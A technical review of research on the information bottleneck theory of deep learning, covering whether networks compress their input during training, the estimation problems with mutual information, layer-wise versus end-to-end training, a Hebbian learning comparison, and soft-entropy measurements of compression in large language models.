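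Label information and measured input information both rose quickly at the start of training. Measured input information then fell slowly over a much longer period. When the network was trained on only 5% of the data, label information also fell during this later period, which is a sign of overfitting. The exact input information, however, was almost certainly 12 bits throughout, because a tanh layer with typical weights gives each of the 4,096 inputs a different output.

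Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that deep networks generalise well because they compress their input. They attributed this compression to stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples. Once the network fits the data, the updates become mostly random, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected these random updates to erase details of the input that aren't needed to predict the label.

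Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU when the team used an estimator that adds noise. As the single-neuron example suggests, tanh networks appear to compress because training pushes their outputs towards the two ends of the range.

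Networks compressed about as much when Saxe and colleagues calculated every update from the full training set as when they used random batches. The change from consistent to mostly random updates also occurred in networks that didn't compress.

The team tested whether compression is linked to generalisation by training deep linear networks on data from another linear network, which let them calculate mutual information without binning. One network generalised well and another overfitted, but neither compressed. A tanh network compressed but still overfitted badly.

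A further experiment included input coordinates that were unrelated to the label. The hidden layers lost information about these coordinates while learning the label, not in a later phase. Total information about the input, I(X;Z), could still rise, so even an accurate measurement of it could fail to show that a network was discarding irrelevant information.

Saxe and colleagues also show that networks with identical outputs can have different estimates of retained information. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by w₁ in one layer and by w₂ in the next. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten changes no predictions. But if the input has a variance of 1 and the estimator adds noise with a variance of 0.1 after the first layer, increasing w₁ from 1 to 10 raises the estimate from 1.7 to 5.0 bits. The two networks have the same error, so the estimate can't predict it.

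### Making the noise part of the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues removed some of this arbitrariness by adding Gaussian noise to every neuron's output during the network's normal operation. The information a layer retains about the input is then finite, and it describes what later layers receive. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a tanh network with a noise level of around 0.01 performs much like a noiseless one and learns closely related representations.

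In these noisy networks, input information sometimes really did fall. This happened when training pulled examples of the same class together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Goldfeld and colleagues found that binned estimates follow the same clustering, so the original experiments can reasonably be interpreted as measuring how tightly the network groups its inputs.

In a noisy version of the original network, though, input information rose and fell several times instead of falling in a single compression phase. A penalty prevented compression altogether by keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops them from shrinking some directions much more than others. Some networks also classified very well without forming clusters, so Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

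Binning fails to detect clustering in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network with tanh neurons and found that even with only two bins per neuron, almost every image had a cell to itself. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ such cells, so two images of the same object will usually differ in at least one coordinate. The estimate therefore stays at its maximum even if the images have moved much closer together.

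### Later measurements

Chelombiev and colleagues argued for bins that adapt to each layer's activity at each point in training. With this method, some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't, depending on their initial weights, and there was no compression on average. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress. Compression was linked with generalisation only in the final layer, which outputs the class probabilities. As a network becomes more confident, its outputs approach a few fixed patterns, one for each class, so compression in that layer may result from accurate prediction rather than cause it.

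A few studies avoided the estimation problem by using networks whose input information is finite.

- Nguyen and Choi calculated the exact values for a network of random binary neurons on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. Input and label information both rose throughout training. There was no compression phase even when the training objective penalised input information.
- Balda and colleagues took the predicted class itself as the representation. Its information about the input also rose, and they proved that this information has a lower limit that increases with training time.
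- Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, mainly on a regression task, and found no compression. When these networks overfitted, input information rose while label information on new data fell.

The last result is consistent with the idea that extra input information can accompany overfitting, but it does not support a separate compression phase. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no compression and nine found it only in some cases. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation.

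Geiger concludes that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Convolutional layers are the clearest evidence that it isn't necessary, because their estimated information about the input stays close to the maximum throughout training in networks that classify well. He also warns against comparing results from different estimators. Two studies can appear to contradict each other when they have measured different properties of similar networks.

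### Larger image networks

Results for larger networks remain mixed. In 2020, *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* reported a compression phase in VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with the information estimated by a neural network. Adding mutual-information terms to the training objective also improved test accuracy and reduced overfitting. But these terms changed the training, so the improvement isn't evidence that ordinary training works by compressing.

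Issitt, Merino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, found no general compression in VGG-16 or the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained each network on Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with either ReLU or tanh activations. To estimate mutual information, they averaged each channel over the image and sorted the averages into 20 bins. They then compared the estimate before training with the one at the point of highest accuracy.

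During training, information about the input rose in some runs and fell in others. The more accurate networks did not tend to lose it, and many accurate networks gained it. ReLU networks tended to gain it, while some tanh networks gained it and others lost it. After information about the label had levelled off, information about the input stayed almost constant. These estimates describe only the channel averages, so they would miss any change in where features appear in the image.

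Training did consistently change how label information was distributed within a layer, concentrating it in a small share of the channels. In VGG-16, Issitt and colleagues removed the channels that held 30% of the information about a particular class. Accuracy on the most affected classes fell by 7–19%, compared with 0.5–1% when they removed the same number of random channels. Copying the most informative channels into another network of the same design lowered that network's accuracy, so these channels are useful only with the rest of their own network.

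The team then tried to encourage this pattern with an extra training term based on how strongly each layer depends on the labels. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.4%, but ResNet-18 barely improved. The team describes the term as a reward, but the printed formula adds it to a loss that training minimises, which would discourage dependence on the labels. Each layer's term had a weight of only 0.00001, so such a large gain needs replication.

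Spiridonov and colleagues tested which properties of trained weights affect recoverability, their measure of how much of a layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct. They started with random weights and copied one property at a time from the trained layer. A weight matrix's singular vectors are the input directions it acts on and the output directions it maps them to, and its singular values are how much it scales each input direction. Copying the singular vectors raised average recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values lowered it in all 13, as did matching how rarely each channel responds in the trained network.

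These effects can cancel out, so recoverability can change little overall even when training greatly changes what a layer keeps. In ResNet-50, the singular vectors raised recoverability by 0.035, while the singular values and the rarer responses lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022. Recoverability in the fully trained layers was only 0.003 lower than in random ones.

### Training all layers together or one at a time

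Most networks learn by end-to-end training, in which backpropagation carries the error at the output back through every layer. In layer-wise training, each layer has its own small classifier and learns only from that classifier's error. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) compared the two on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy with the standard classification loss. For layer-wise training, it shows the better result from two classifier sizes.

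| Network | End-to-end | Layer-wise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 90.4% |

Going from the shallowest network to the deepest added 3.2 points with end-to-end training but only 1.1 points with layer-wise training. A possible explanation comes from linear probes, whose accuracy rose sharply in the early layers and then stopped improving with layer-wise training, but rose gradually throughout the network with end-to-end training.

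Sakamoto and Sato then tested whether the early layers had lost useful information. They took a layer-wise ResNet50 with 89.9% accuracy, kept the layers up to the point where the probes stopped improving, and retrained all the later layers together. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for the network trained end to end. The later layers had the same design as those in the end-to-end network, so the early layers must have lost useful information or left it in a form that the later layers couldn't learn to use.

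A three-bit example shows how this can happen. Suppose the label is 1 when the first two bits differ, and the third bit is a copy of the label that is wrong 11% of the time. The first layer can pass on only two of the three bits. If its own linear classifier must predict the label, its best choice includes the third bit, because a linear rule has an error of 11% with that bit and 25% without it. No later layer can then do better than 11%. With end-to-end training, the first layer can pass on the first two bits and a later layer can compare them, which brings the error to zero. Both choices keep exactly 2 bits of information about the input.

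Sakamoto and Sato used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of mutual information to follow the real networks through training. HSIC measures whether examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. In the middle layers, end-to-end training produced a stronger dependence on the labels than layer-wise training did, even though the classes were harder to separate with a linear rule.

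In the deeper networks, end-to-end training also gave layers different roles. The middle layers became less dependent on the input, while the final layer stayed strongly dependent on the labels. Layer-wise training reduced dependence on the input in every layer, and a variant designed to preserve the input increased it in every layer. Only end-to-end training produced bottleneck-like behaviour in the final layer. HSIC, the measure of dependence, is also affected by how a representation is arranged, so it doesn't show how many bits each layer discarded.

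### Backpropagation and a biologically inspired rule

*Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning* (Stricker, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2024) compared three ways of training a network with one hidden layer to recognise the handwritten digits 1, 2 and 6. The first was ordinary backpropagation. The second added constraints that keep the weights non-negative and the activity sparse. The third was the paper's own rule, based on the Hebbian idea that connections between neurons that are active together should grow stronger.

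Under the Hebbian rule, hidden neurons compete to represent the input and learn without labels. The output layer combines a similar rule with trial and error, making small random changes to its weights and shifting them further in the same direction if the error falls.

| Hidden neurons | Training method | Estimated input information | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Backpropagation | 22.5 bits | 99.0% |
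| 10 | Constrained backpropagation | 16.1 | 98.3% |
| 10 | Hebbian rule | 12.8 | 64.3% |
| 200 | Backpropagation | 518.8 | 99.2% |
| 200 | Constrained backpropagation | 402.9 | 99.1% |
| 200 | Hebbian rule | 372.7 | 95.6% |

For a given number of neurons, the method that kept the most information was also the most accurate, and the methods ranked the same with 30 and 100 neurons. But the amount of information doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Backpropagation reached 99% accuracy with an estimated 22.5 bits, while the Hebbian network made more than four times as many errors with 372.7 bits. Three classes require at most 1.58 bits of label information, so nearly all the information in every row is irrelevant to the label.

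The Hebbian network's lower accuracy may have two causes. Its hidden layer learned without labels, so nothing in its training specifically favoured the features that distinguish a 1 from a 6. Its output layer also learned by a less precise method, so it may have made poor use of the hidden layer. Training the same classifier on the hidden layer of each of the three networks would separate these causes, but the accuracies in the table are for complete networks.

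There is also reason to be cautious about the information estimates. Stricker and colleagues froze the hidden layer, added a noisy layer on top, and estimated the noisy layer's information with the same kind of upper bound that *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* uses as a penalty. They didn't penalise information when training the noisy layer, so little kept its noise from becoming very small, which would make the estimate very large. The noisy layer also had half as many units as the hidden layer, so it was larger in wider networks, which partly explains their higher estimates.

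The Hebbian rule's clearest advantage is that it needs far fewer connections. Judging by the reported figures, a network with 200 hidden neurons used about 800 nonzero connections from the image to the hidden layer, compared with about 157,000 under backpropagation. Stricker and colleagues say that the higher information under backpropagation fits earlier findings that link more information with worse generalisation. Their test results don't show this link, since the networks with more information were usually more accurate. They don't report training accuracy, so generalisation gaps can't be compared.

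### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in large language models. Ordinary binning is impractical at this scale, so they used a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale each internal state to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Choose n random directions as reference points.
3. Give each state a share in every reference point, with larger shares for closer ones. The shares add up to 1.
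4. Average the shares over all states and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Divide by log n, so that the value lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.

The estimate of I(X;Z) is this entropy minus the average entropy among states that have the same X. In the main results, X is the current token and Y is the next token. Other versions use sequences of two, three or four tokens. The team couldn't use the whole preceding text as X because most long contexts occur only once. All the estimates use 10,000 samples of web text.

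OLMo2 7B is a language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Its input information and label information both rose at first. Input information then fell for most of the remaining training, as prediction loss levelled off. During this fall, label information stayed roughly constant for single tokens but fell for longer sequences.

A version with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. The version with one billion had the initial rise but no sustained compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to compress data this complex.

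The ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) measures how efficiently a model compresses its input X into a representation Z that predicts the next token Y. If X is everything the encoder receives, the ratio can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 when Z contains no nuisance information. If X is only the current token, the ratio can exceed 1, because Z also depends on earlier tokens and so may contain information about the next token that the current one lacks. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing models than to proving that any of them is optimal.

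The team compared these measures with the average scores of 47 open-weight models on six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
| Label information | 0.08 |
| Label information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher, but so did models with more information about longer sequences, beyond what the current token provides. Good models seem to devote less of their states to the identity of a single token and more to its context.

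Conklin and colleagues separately measured preference information, which is how much information a model's states contain about whether an answer is the one people preferred. They estimated it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Preference information had the strongest correlation with average scores and, unlike the compression ratio, also predicted how well models follow instructions. In two model families, training after the main pre-training stage could increase preference information while hardly changing input information.

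### How a model can compress without losing the prompt

These results are consistent with the theorem that different prompts almost always have different final states, both before and after training. Soft entropy measures how far apart the directions of the states are, and states can become closer without becoming equal.

Suppose there are two equally likely tokens and two reference points. Early in training, the first token's state has shares of 90% and 10% in the two points, and the second token's state has the reverse. The average shares are 50% and 50%, which have an entropy of 1 bit. Each token's own shares have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimated input information is the difference, 0.53 bits. If training moves the shares to 60% and 40% for the first token and the reverse for the second, the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. The two states still differ, so anyone who can read them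 exactly can identify the token every time.

Using the current token as X widens the difference between the two quantities. The injectivity theorem concerns the whole prompt, while the estimate measures only how well a coarse view of the states distinguishes one token from another. States for the same token can also spread out as the model makes more use of context, which lowers the estimate without removing any information. Conklin and colleagues say their values hold only for a particular sample of text and don't claim to measure the true entropy of a model's states.

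### Why the correlations do not establish a cause

The 47 models differ in size, training data and training methods as well as compression, and models from the same family share many of these features. Better data could improve both the compression ratio and the benchmark scores. The team also calculated correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but not for the other differences.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, particularly for preference information. People tend to prefer correct and clear answers. A model that is good at recognising such answers will probably have different states for good and bad ones, so preference information could be a result of ability rather than a cause of it. Additional training that raises preference information also changes the model in many other ways, any of which could affect the scores.

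The OLMo2 results have a similar limitation because they come from tracking a few models over time. Input information fell as the loss levelled off, but other things also change late in training. A stronger test would be to train models that differ only in how much they compress and compare their scores. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the compression ratio to decide when to stop training or which copy of a model to keep, but leave those experiments to future work.
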